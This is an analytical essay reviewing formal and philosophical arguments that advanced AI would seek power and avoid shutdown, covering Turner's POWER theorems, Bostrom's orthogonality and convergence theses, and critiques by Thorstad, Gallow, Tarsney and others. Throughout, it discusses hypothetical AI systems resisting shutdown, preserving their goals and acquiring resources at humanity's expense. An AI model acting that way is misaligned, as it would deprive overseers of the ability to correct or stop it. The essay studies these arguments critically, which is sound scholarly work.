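Suppose the rewards for the four rooms are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. There are 24 ways to assign them. The 0.9 goes to the left room in 6 of these and to a room on the right in the other 18, so the right door is optimal in 18 of the 24. In the theorems, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever numbers you start with, at least as many rearrangements satisfy it as violate it. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows a tie.

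The proofs rely on swapping rewards. Whenever the left door is strictly better, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes the right door better. Every reward function that favours the left therefore has a counterpart that favours the right.

This works only in environments with a suitable symmetry. One group of theorems holds for any discount rate and requires that, once you relabel the rooms, everything the robot could do behind the left door has a counterpart with the same timing behind the right door. The timing matters because an impatient robot might prefer a worse room that it can reach sooner. The proof that the right door leads to more POWER also requires that the robot can't return to the fork after going left. The proof that the right door is optimal for most reward functions requires that the robot can reach each area only through its door. Many everyday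 choices fail these conditions because people can change their minds and go back.

Another group of theorems covers policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, where only the long-run outcome matters, not how long it takes to get there. If one set of possible long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another set, and the two sets are suitably separate, optimal policies tend to reach an outcome in the larger set. They therefore tend not to reach any single outcome named in advance, as long as there are others.

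The most important case is shutdown, which researchers often model as a state that the system can never leave. Shutdown is then only one of the states where the system could end up, and entering it rules out all the others, so for most reward functions the policy with the highest average reward avoids it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which the game ends when a ghost catches the player. They keep the rules of movement but vary the reward function. Staying alive tends to be optimal, even though most of these reward functions look nothing like the game's own score, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

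A move can lead to more POWER and still not be optimal for most reward functions. In one small environment, going north keeps three resting places within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of them. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.75 after going north and 0.67 after going north-east. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is the longer route whenever the best place is one of the two that both routes reach.

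### From reward functions to trained systems

"Going right is optimal for most reward functions" is a statement about a mathematical collection. To conclude that a particular robot will probably go right, you also need to believe that:

- the robot has a goal that a reward function can represent
- it is good enough at pursuing the goal to find the right door when that is the better choice
- whatever gave the robot its goal was not biased towards the left room.

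If every customer kept their laundry in the left room, a factory might sell only robots that go left. The theorem would still be true, but it would not help predict what the robots do.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents would seek power. But they also write that agents which optimise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". An agent that does this is already pursuing a goal, and the theorem supports the claim only if that goal is among the majority that favour avoiding shutdown.

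Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later removed the need for optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on an adjustable setting, which they call a parameter. The procedure is retargetable from option A to option B if certain changes to the setting switch its choice from A to B.

In one of their examples, a procedure has settings from 1 to 6 and picks A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number turns A into B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that always picks A isn't retargetable. If B stands for a larger set of outcomes, such as everything Pac-Man can do while alive, a retargetable procedure picks an outcome from that set for most settings.

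This result is much more general because it applies to procedures that are far from optimal. However, it is still based on counting settings. If a manufacturer sets every machine to 1 before shipping it, every machine will pick A.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to bring training into the argument. They define a system's training-compatible goals as all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. There are often several. For example, in the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both compatible with its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

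Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the trained agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose that shutting down is optimal for some training-compatible goal. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once, but it could return to certain other states repeatedly, so shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those states. If you swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states, carrying on becomes optimal. The new goal is still compatible with the agent's training because the agent never visited these states in training.

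If there are n states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour avoiding it, and no two goals that favour shutdown share a partner. So at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is three quarters if n is 3 and 99% if n is 99.

Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that their proof depends on. Rewards can't be negative, because an agent that expected to lose something at every step might prefer to stop. The agent must give enough weight to the future and must be unable to return to any state from its training. Above all, they assume that the agent learns a goal during training and that this goal is chosen at random from the training-compatible set.

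The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, which is the pursuit reading itself, so it can't be evidence for that reading. Its assumption that the goal is chosen at random also seems doubtful. Many rules fit the series 2, 4, 6, 8, but people don't choose among them at random. A training method might likewise heavily favour some compatible goals over others, and the favoured goals could be ones that support shutdown or ones that oppose it.

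The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, each of two states in one room at 2, and each of two states in another room at 1. Most rearrangements of these numbers would make the agent avoid shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had those values instead.

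Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't think he was lucky to avoid having the reverse values, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made them unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him much more likely to be a criminal.

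This is a strong objection to using the count as a probability. It doesn't show that trained systems will have good values, which depends on how well training works. Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this, partly because language models already have a good grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. But an answer in a chat is much better evidence that a model knows something is wrong than that a more capable system would refrain from doing it. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad separates moral understanding from moral motivation and accepts that a superintelligent agent might have the first without the second. He argues that anyone who predicts disaster has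 to give reasons for expecting it.

Turner has become critical of how people use the theorems, including how he once used them. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he blames the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximise reward, and writes that because of it "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". A system trained with rewards need not maximise them, since it may have learned habits that happened to earn reward in training, or a goal unrelated to reward.

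Turner has also conceded to a critic that it was a mistake to reason about optimal policies at all. He thinks his paper with Tadepalli is less prone to this error and more likely to apply to realistic systems. He still finds the theorems informative about systems that choose by comparing outcomes they care about, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. Such a system already shows the first mark of pursuit, choosing actions for their effect on an outcome, and the theorems then give some indication of the means it would probably use.

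### Counting the options

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an option. Thorstad asks what would happen if the designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

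Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad choices. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then designers can make agents safe by offering it to them. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they lose their own argument that agents would avoid shutdown, which also relies on the number of states.

The number of states is a poor guide to whether a system will avoid shutdown, since it depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. A simpler argument doesn't need the count. A system that wants to keep a factory running can't do so while it is switched off or busy with an unrelated task, so it has a reason to avoid both. This argument applies only to a system with a goal in the outside world, and only while it has that goal.

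In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) measures a position by the set of lotteries it offers rather than by counting states. These lotteries are all the probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent could bring about from that position. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose utilities (numbers for how much it values each outcome) come from an unknown random process. The process must treat all outcomes alike and allow every pattern of preferences except indifference between all outcomes.

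If one position offers every lottery that another does and others too, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the other position's options in every direction, as a general-purpose resource like money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival usually gives more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had died. Free information usually does too, because an agent can always ignore it.

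Real choices tend to open some options and close others, so these comparisons often don't apply. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions, by power or anything else, can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. To see why, suppose a restaurant serves you one of four dishes at random. You can either remove one dish, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3, or raise one dish's probability to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6.

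If you dislike one dish and enjoy the other three equally, striking off the one you dislike guarantees that you enjoy your meal, while boosting a dish gives you a 5/6 chance. If you enjoy only one dish, boosting it is better because it raises your chance of getting that dish to 1/2, compared with 1/3 if you strike off another. Whether it is more powerful to avoid the worst outcome or to promote the best one therefore depends on what you want. If your utility for each dish were a random number between 0 and 1, as in the robot example, both options would average exactly 0.6.

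POWER can rank all the states in an environment only after the analyst chooses a distribution of goals. An analyst who knows little about the goals AI systems will have can't tell which distribution to choose.

### How much power, and over whom

Even an agent that does seek power might seek only a little. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of the instrumental convergence thesis tend to treat as one. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them to such an extent that success would permanently disempower humanity.

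Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. Agents often have several goals, and what serves one may damage another. A reward function can represent a mixture of goals, so the theorems don't exclude such agents, but something useful for most goals isn't necessarily worth pursuing regardless of the harm to an agent's other goals.

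He also argues that the theorems about shutdown support the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make an agent that is trying to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it doesn't show that agents are likely to try. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Having more POWER just means being better placed to achieve goals, which could include saving the whales.

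According to Tarsney, power predicts behaviour better when an agent could get nearly all of it. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer a different position. Such an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to gain absolute power, unless it already expected an excellent result. He thinks the prediction is much weaker if AI systems operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and pursuing it means giving up things like a quiet private life. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he mentions that these systems could have values that make them averse to seeking power.

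Seeking power also doesn't have to mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but are so deferential that they would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings without taking any from the others. Power plausibly becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since one can't be sure of getting its way while another can prevent it. Neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues offer a formal account of when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

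## How to check a risk argument for a change of reading

The POWER theorems describe what would be best for a system if it had one goal or another. To predict what a particular system will do from them, we must also assume that it has a goal. Many arguments about AI risk depend on the same assumption, which is easy to leave out because each sentence can be true even when "achieve goals" changes meaning from one sentence to the next.

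There is a simple way to look for the change:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as separate sentences.
2. Mark each one "able to achieve" or "pursues".
3. Find the step where the mark changes, and look for a premise that justifies it.

Here is the check on a short argument about a chess engine:

- The engine can beat any human player. (able to achieve)
- Anyone who wants to win a game on this laptop needs the laptop to stay on. (pursues)
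- Therefore the engine will try to stop its owner from closing the laptop. (pursues)

Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false. The premise about the laptop applies only to players who want to win, and the argument has no premise that the engine wants to win. Premises about pursuit often have a condition like this, so it helps to write the condition into the mark ("pursues, if it wants to win") and check whether another premise establishes that it is met.

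An argument that fails the check may still have a true conclusion. The check only shows which claim still needs support.

### The two theses

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out two theses that much of the later writing on AI risk relies on. The **orthogonality thesis** is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with "more or less any final goal". The name refers to a graph with intelligence and goals on perpendicular axes, where each point is a possible agent. For example, a superintelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi for ever.

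Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't require sensible goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't mind any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but maintains that the man could still be extremely intelligent, because he might be excellent at planning his strange life. Intelligence in this sense is an ability that can serve any goal, so the orthogonality thesis gets the mark "able to achieve".

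The thesis includes the words "more or less" because it has a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complex goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The **instrumental convergence thesis** is Bostrom's claim that certain means would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives", but Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing one helps most people with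 most of their goals.

In his argument about survival, for example, an agent has a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can often make the goal more likely to come about, so it has a reason to stay in existence now, even if it places no value on its own survival. The argument assumes that the agent has a goal, so the mark is "pursues, if it has a final goal that reaches into the future".

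Orthogonality is about final goals and convergence is about instrumental ones, so the theses are compatible even though they can seem to contradict each other. According to the theses, intelligent agents can have almost any final goals but will have similar instrumental ones. For example, an agent that counts sand and an agent that calculates pi have different final goals, but both need electricity.

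### The missing premise

People who cite the two theses often draw a conclusion about what superintelligent systems will do. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Some future AI system will be superintelligent, meaning far better than any human at means-ends reasoning. (able to achieve)
2. That level of ability could go with more or less any final goal. (able to achieve)
3. If a superintelligent system has a final goal that reaches into the future, it will probably pursue survival and resources. (pursues, if it has such a goal)
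4. Therefore, the superintelligent system will probably pursue survival and resources. (pursues)

None of the premises meets the condition in the third line. Both theses can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, as in a world whose only superintelligent system translates sentences and sits idle between them. The orthogonality thesis is true there because someone could build an equally intelligent system that wanted to count sand. The convergence thesis is true because the sand-counter would probably protect its power supply. But the conclusion is false because the translator doesn't protect anything or seek power. The argument needs the further premise that **the system has a final goal that reaches into the future**.

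Bostrom's own conclusions are more careful than this reconstruction. He writes that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate pi would leave human interests alone, which is a claim about a system that already has a goal. But his setup makes this condition easy to forget, because every point on his graph has a position on the goal axis, which leaves no place for a system without a final goal. He also writes that convergence may let us predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if we know almost nothing about its final goals. We would still need to know that it has one. Similarly, you can predict that a friend who is going out will put on her shoes even if you don't know where she is going, but not if she might stay at home.

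Other philosophers have noticed this assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) write that both theses rely on AI systems having goals of some kind, and that this may deserve further scrutiny. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) asks why a superintelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of those things, or anything else. Most technology performs tasks but has desires only in a loose, metaphorical sense. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside to examine convergence.

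Suppose, for illustration, that convergence holds for 90% of final goals that reach into the future, and that there is a 20% chance that a given system has such a goal. The argument then supports an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.2) that the system will pursue survival and resources for this reason. An answer of 90% would leave out the uncertainty about whether the system has such a goal.

| Convergence holds for | Chance that the system has such a goal | Chance the argument supports |
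|---|---|---|
| 90% of such goals | 20% | 18% |
| 100% of such goals | 20% | 20% |
| 90% of such goals | 40% | 36% |
| 50% of such goals | 20% | 10% |

Much of the formal work has been on convergence, but in this example a perfect proof of convergence would add only two percentage points, while evidence that doubled the chance of a long-term goal would add eighteen.

The 18% excludes cases where the system seeks power because a user tells it to or because its developers want it to. Those cases need separate estimates. Multiplying also requires assuming that the system's goal is typical. If training tended to produce the 10% of goals for which convergence fails, the answer would be much lower than 18%.

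### Possible goals and probable goals

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom explains in a footnote that almost any combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible under the thesis, but that this doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. People often use the thesis to support two much stronger claims: that a superintelligent system is fairly likely to have a harmful goal, and that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so we should treat the system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. The name adds to the confusion, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated.

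A factory can paint an ambulance any colour, whatever the size of its engine, but pink ambulances are rarer than white ones because people choose the colour for a reason. Suppose there are 1,000 goals a system could have and only ten of them are safe. A goal drawn at random would be safe 1% of the time, while developers aiming for a safe one might succeed 70% of the time. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one we are in.

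Bostrom makes a separate claim about probability. He thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. If he is right, some goals are more likely than others, so an AI's goal is not a random draw. Whether he is right depends on how people build AI systems. He also describes two ways to predict a superintelligence's goals from its origin. Competent designers may give it the goal they intended, and a digital copy of a human brain may inherit that human's motives. Evidence about a system's origin could also help establish that it has a long-term goal at all.

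Thorstad's objection to treating a count of goals as a probability applies here too, because the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have. Bales and colleagues, who take up a similar point from Goertzel, add that if there are strong reasons to think those goals will be essentially arbitrary, someone should state the reasons more clearly.

The orthogonality thesis is still useful against the common reassurance that a superintelligent system would be too wise to do anything terrible. Bostrom uses it to warn against expecting a superintelligence to have benevolence, scientific curiosity or a taste for simple pleasures just because wise humans have them. That is a good reason not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals, but it doesn't make a system any more likely to have a goal.

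### Goals that end with the task

If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, even a high level can serve a modest one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses this point to argue that the orthogonality thesis undercuts the generality of instrumental convergence. His example is Google's neural translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. More intelligence would improve the translation without enlarging the goal. Such a system gains nothing from gathering resources or preserving itself for the long term, and would waste effort if it tried. Developers who optimise the system for its task can therefore train out such behaviour, and even the planning that would lead to it.

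Drexler is right that this is compatible with both theses. The convergence thesis covers only "a wide range" of goals, and he points out that Bostrom's discussion in the 2014 book that restated it suggests a key condition, that the final goals concern the future. The invented 20% might be a 50% chance that the system has a final goal at all, multiplied by a 40% chance that the goal outlasts the task. A developer who builds only systems with short tasks reduces the 40%.

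A goal can sound modest without being limited, though. Around 1990, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could lead a system to turn all the resources it could reach into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent is almost certain it has succeeded, but a recount would make it slightly more certain. If nothing else matters to the agent, even a tiny gain is worth having, so it keeps counting and collects more resources to run better tests.

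The agent stops recounting if each recount carries a penalty. Suppose success is worth 100 points to the agent and each recount takes away one point. If the agent is 99.9% sure of its paperclip count, a perfect recount could gain it at most a tenth of a point, so it stops. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Building advanced technology would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. After the delivery, however, the agent might start checking that the milk had arrived, for the same reason that the paperclip agent recounts, unless its goal gave it a reason to stop. To decide whether a goal is limited, a reader should therefore ask what the system would still have a reason to do after finishing the task.

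Drexler also doubts that the convergence thesis applies to every intelligent system, since programs that prove theorems, translate books or optimise designs are not agents in the ordinary sense. He accepts that the tendencies on Bostrom's list will appear anyway. Self-driving cars avoid crashes, useful software tends to stay in use, and AI services that people pay for acquire resources. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for growth such as a plant's bending towards light. The world economy also gathers resources and improves technology, and it can be useful to talk as though it had a will, but it isn't an agent with a plan.

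Drexler calls it essentially circular to argue that a large network of AI services would turn itself into a single agent because that would help it gain resources and survive. The network would already have to be pursuing long-term goals to make itself into something that pursues them.

His argument has the same limit as the orthogonality thesis, because showing that highly intelligent systems could have short-term goals doesn't show that people will build them that way. He argues separately that such systems would be practical and meet most human needs.

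### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom's convergence thesis contains a change of reading. It starts with what would help an agent if the agent had it, then moves, after the word "implying", to what agents are likely to pursue. Like Thorstad, Gallow separates these two claims, and he argues that the second doesn't follow from the first even for an agent that certainly has goals. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what getting it would require, the chance of failure and the alternatives. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, for example, but he values the time it would take more than the money. He criticises the common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain something, because it can mean either that having the thing would be useful or that pursuing it would be rational.

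A defender of convergence might answer that a superintelligence could gain resources while giving up little. Gallow replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires, which we shouldn't guess under the orthogonality thesis. His reply seems too strong as a general rule, since a system that works faster usually gives up less of whatever else it could be doing. But it is right about an agent that dislikes the action itself. For example, an agent that wants to spend every moment calculating pi might not want to stop to dismantle humanity. Gallow lets his agents care about their actions as well as the results. He thinks this suits the real world better than the simpler choices in much of the formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues.

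He then tests convergence with a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same average for each. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options with different expected consequences, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone.

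With three or more options, small differences appear. Suppose that options A and B each lead to one certain outcome, while C leads to a coin toss between two other outcomes, and that the strength of Sia's desire for each outcome is drawn at random from a bell curve. C's value to her is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be very high or very low than a single random number. The best of three options usually has a high value, so Sia chooses C less often, about 30% of the time against 35% each for A and B. If she chooses between only two of them, the odds are still even. Gallow proves in general that Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance if her desires follow such a curve. Still, each of three options has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, and this guaranteed minimum halves with every option added.

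Gallow finds two more biases in Sia's decisions when they have several stages, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. The first supports one item on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

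How much this matters depends on what we know about the system's goals. As Bales and colleagues point out, Gallow's negative results assume that desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and a real system's won't be. People are likely to want systems that run factories or do research, and those goals require power and equipment far more often than random goals do. Gallow's results are therefore a strong reply to someone who argues for convergence while knowing nothing about an AI's goals, but a much weaker reply to someone who has evidence about them. If we had no such evidence and the AI had two options, the 90% in the invented numbers would fall to 50% and the 18% to 10%.

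Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different difficulty. Arguments for convergence need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Bostrom's wording suggests that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. On another account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal more closely. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions people draw from convergence.

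### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also argue that the standard risk argument changes the meaning of a term, in this case "intelligence". In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

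According to Müller and Cannon, the premise about control concerns **general intelligence**, meaning human intelligence but more of it. The orthogonality thesis concerns **instrumental intelligence**, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. They think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but the conclusion follows only if both premises use the word in the same sense.

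They test the orthogonality thesis with each sense of intelligence. If the thesis is about general intelligence, they find it implausible, because humans can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for moral reasons, and an intellect that far exceeded ours in nearly every field should be able to as well. A purely instrumental intelligence is limited to the task it has, which is a different problem. A chess program optimises its moves and has no information about the world outside the board, but an adult playing a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

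Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Risk theorists expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances. To become dangerous in this way, it would have to look beyond the board. Yet risk theorists don't expect it to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, and Müller and Cannon see no good reason to draw the line there.

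In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the system could consider whether some things matter more than Go, but that it might not conclude that they do. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and the standard it has is its present goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by working out which choice would lead to more paperclips. In most situations, that is to keep wanting paperclips. On this view, the AI keeps its goal because it reasons well, and the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence.

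Even an AI that tries to maximize paperclips might change its goal in special cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips in return for switching. The first AI rewrites its goal because that produces more paperclips.

Bales and colleagues also observe that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the sort of self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. If humans can be generally intelligent and still keep dangerous goals, machines might too.

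These replies make it doubtful that reflection would reliably remove a bad goal, but the whole exchange is about systems that already have a goal. General and instrumental intelligence are both abilities. Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would remove the ambiguity that Müller and Cannon found, but the argument would still need the premise that the system has a final goal that extends into the future. Müller and Cannon mention that an AI "may lack motivation altogether". They ask whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would be an existential risk, but leave both questions open.

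Häggström doesn't address whether an AI that could achieve any goal would actually pursue one, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts towards achieving. His account of why an AI would keep its goal assumes that it already has one and uses it to judge any proposed change. A system without a final goal would have no such standard and no reason of its own to resist a change. His argument does give a reason to think that a goal, once present, would last, so even one acquired by accident in training might be hard to remove.

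Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even that. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. They argue that dropping a goal never violates this requirement, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. If they are right, an intelligent system might still keep its goals, but not because it is good at means-ends reasoning.

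Häggström admits that his reply fails if three disputed claims in moral philosophy are all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that anyone who knows them is moved to act on them. He doubts that all three are true, and argues that a chance that they are would lower the risk from AI but not remove it. Their truth would also affect the missing premise, because a system that nobody had given a goal could acquire one just by becoming intelligent enough. Its ability would then lead to pursuit without any further cause. Bostrom argues that even if moral knowledge does motivate, a system might be very good at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. Intelligence in his sense would then not be enough to give it a goal.

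## How to weigh the reasons for expecting ability to bring pursuit

People who expect advanced AI systems to have goals usually give one of four reasons: a competent system avoids wasteful choices and so behaves as if it had a goal, training on long tasks produces systems that keep steering towards an outcome, customers want systems that act for them, or users will supply the goals. Few of them think that moral knowledge will supply the goals. The standard risk argument needs a further premise, that the system has a final goal reaching into the future, and each of the four reasons could help to support it. But they support different kinds of goal, some of which end within minutes.

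### Avoiding wasteful choices

Suppose you prefer onions to pineapple on your pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If you have a mushroom slice, you would pay a cent to swap it for pineapple, another to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom. You would then have the slice you started with and three cents less. The pizza preferences come from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an Arbital article in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why a decision-maker's choices should be consistent with one another.

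Writers on AI call this a coherence argument. Applied to AI systems, it goes like this:

1. A very capable system won't let anyone exploit it in this way.
2. A system that nobody can exploit chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
3. A system that maximises expected utility pursues goals, so we can predict a good deal about what it will do.

Omohundro proposed a version of the first two steps in 2008. The second step relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a system's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, you can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the system always prefers the gamble with the highest average utility. For example, give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the system is indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst,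 the third outcome must have a utility of ½.

Most of the trouble is in the third step. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. One such function gives a utility of 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to every other action. A robot that constantly twitches then gets a perfect score, and so does a system that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". (If the process can end, the function must also give the system nothing more after its first deviation. Otherwise the system might gain by deviating once to keep the process going.) Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, because it doesn't want anything that could be taken from it.

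Shah thinks such a system could be intelligent. It might know how the world would develop and how to bring about different outcomes, but never act on that knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about what people build, which isn't part of the theorem.

Coherence does rule out some behavior if the utility function must rate outcomes, such as how many diamonds exist, rather than the system's own movements. But this requirement assumes that the system cares about outcomes, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove, and Shah sees no reason to grant that.

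Even a system that cares about outcomes may make choices that no utility function can explain. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) describes agents that have no preference between a short run and a long one, though they may prefer one short run to another. Suppose such an agent always takes £2 over £1 when both come with an early shutdown, but chooses at random between either of those and £5 with a late shutdown. A utility function would have to give the £5 the same utility as both the £2 and the £1. The £2 and the £1 would then have equal utility, yet the agent always takes the £2. A swindler might try to get the agent to trade the £2 for the £5 and then the £5 for the £1. The agent can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

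According to Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* argues that all three claims in the argument are false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser of expected utility will do. The first claim could fail if, for example, a system left a small inconsistency in place because removing it would take more resources than it would save.

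Grace (2021) defends a more modest version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She disputes Shah's conclusion and maintains that coherence still pushes systems towards being goal-directed, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* separates whether systems will become more coherent from how coherent systems behave, and accepts Shah's point that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

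The modest version is plausible for a system that already cares about some outcomes. If two of its habits work against each other, it has a reason to drop one, and doing so will make it pursue those outcomes more consistently. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it doesn't care about any outcome.

Defenders can also argue that training would weed out the twitching robot, because a system that runs in circles gets poor grades if developers grade it by later results. That may well be right, but this argument is about training and doesn't depend on any theorem about utility.

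So coherence alone doesn't establish any of the three kinds of goal, and it doesn't make a short-lived goal last longer. A strong chess engine evaluates positions fairly consistently but has no preferences about what happens after the game.

### Training on long tasks

In 2023, AI systems were poor at large engineering projects and didn't seem to want much. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that these were more or less the same fact. A long-horizon task, such as writing a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, takes many steps over a long time.

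Soares uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People don't think a blender wants to blend apples, but they might begin to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense is close to two of the marks of pursuit, adjusting to obstacles and persisting.

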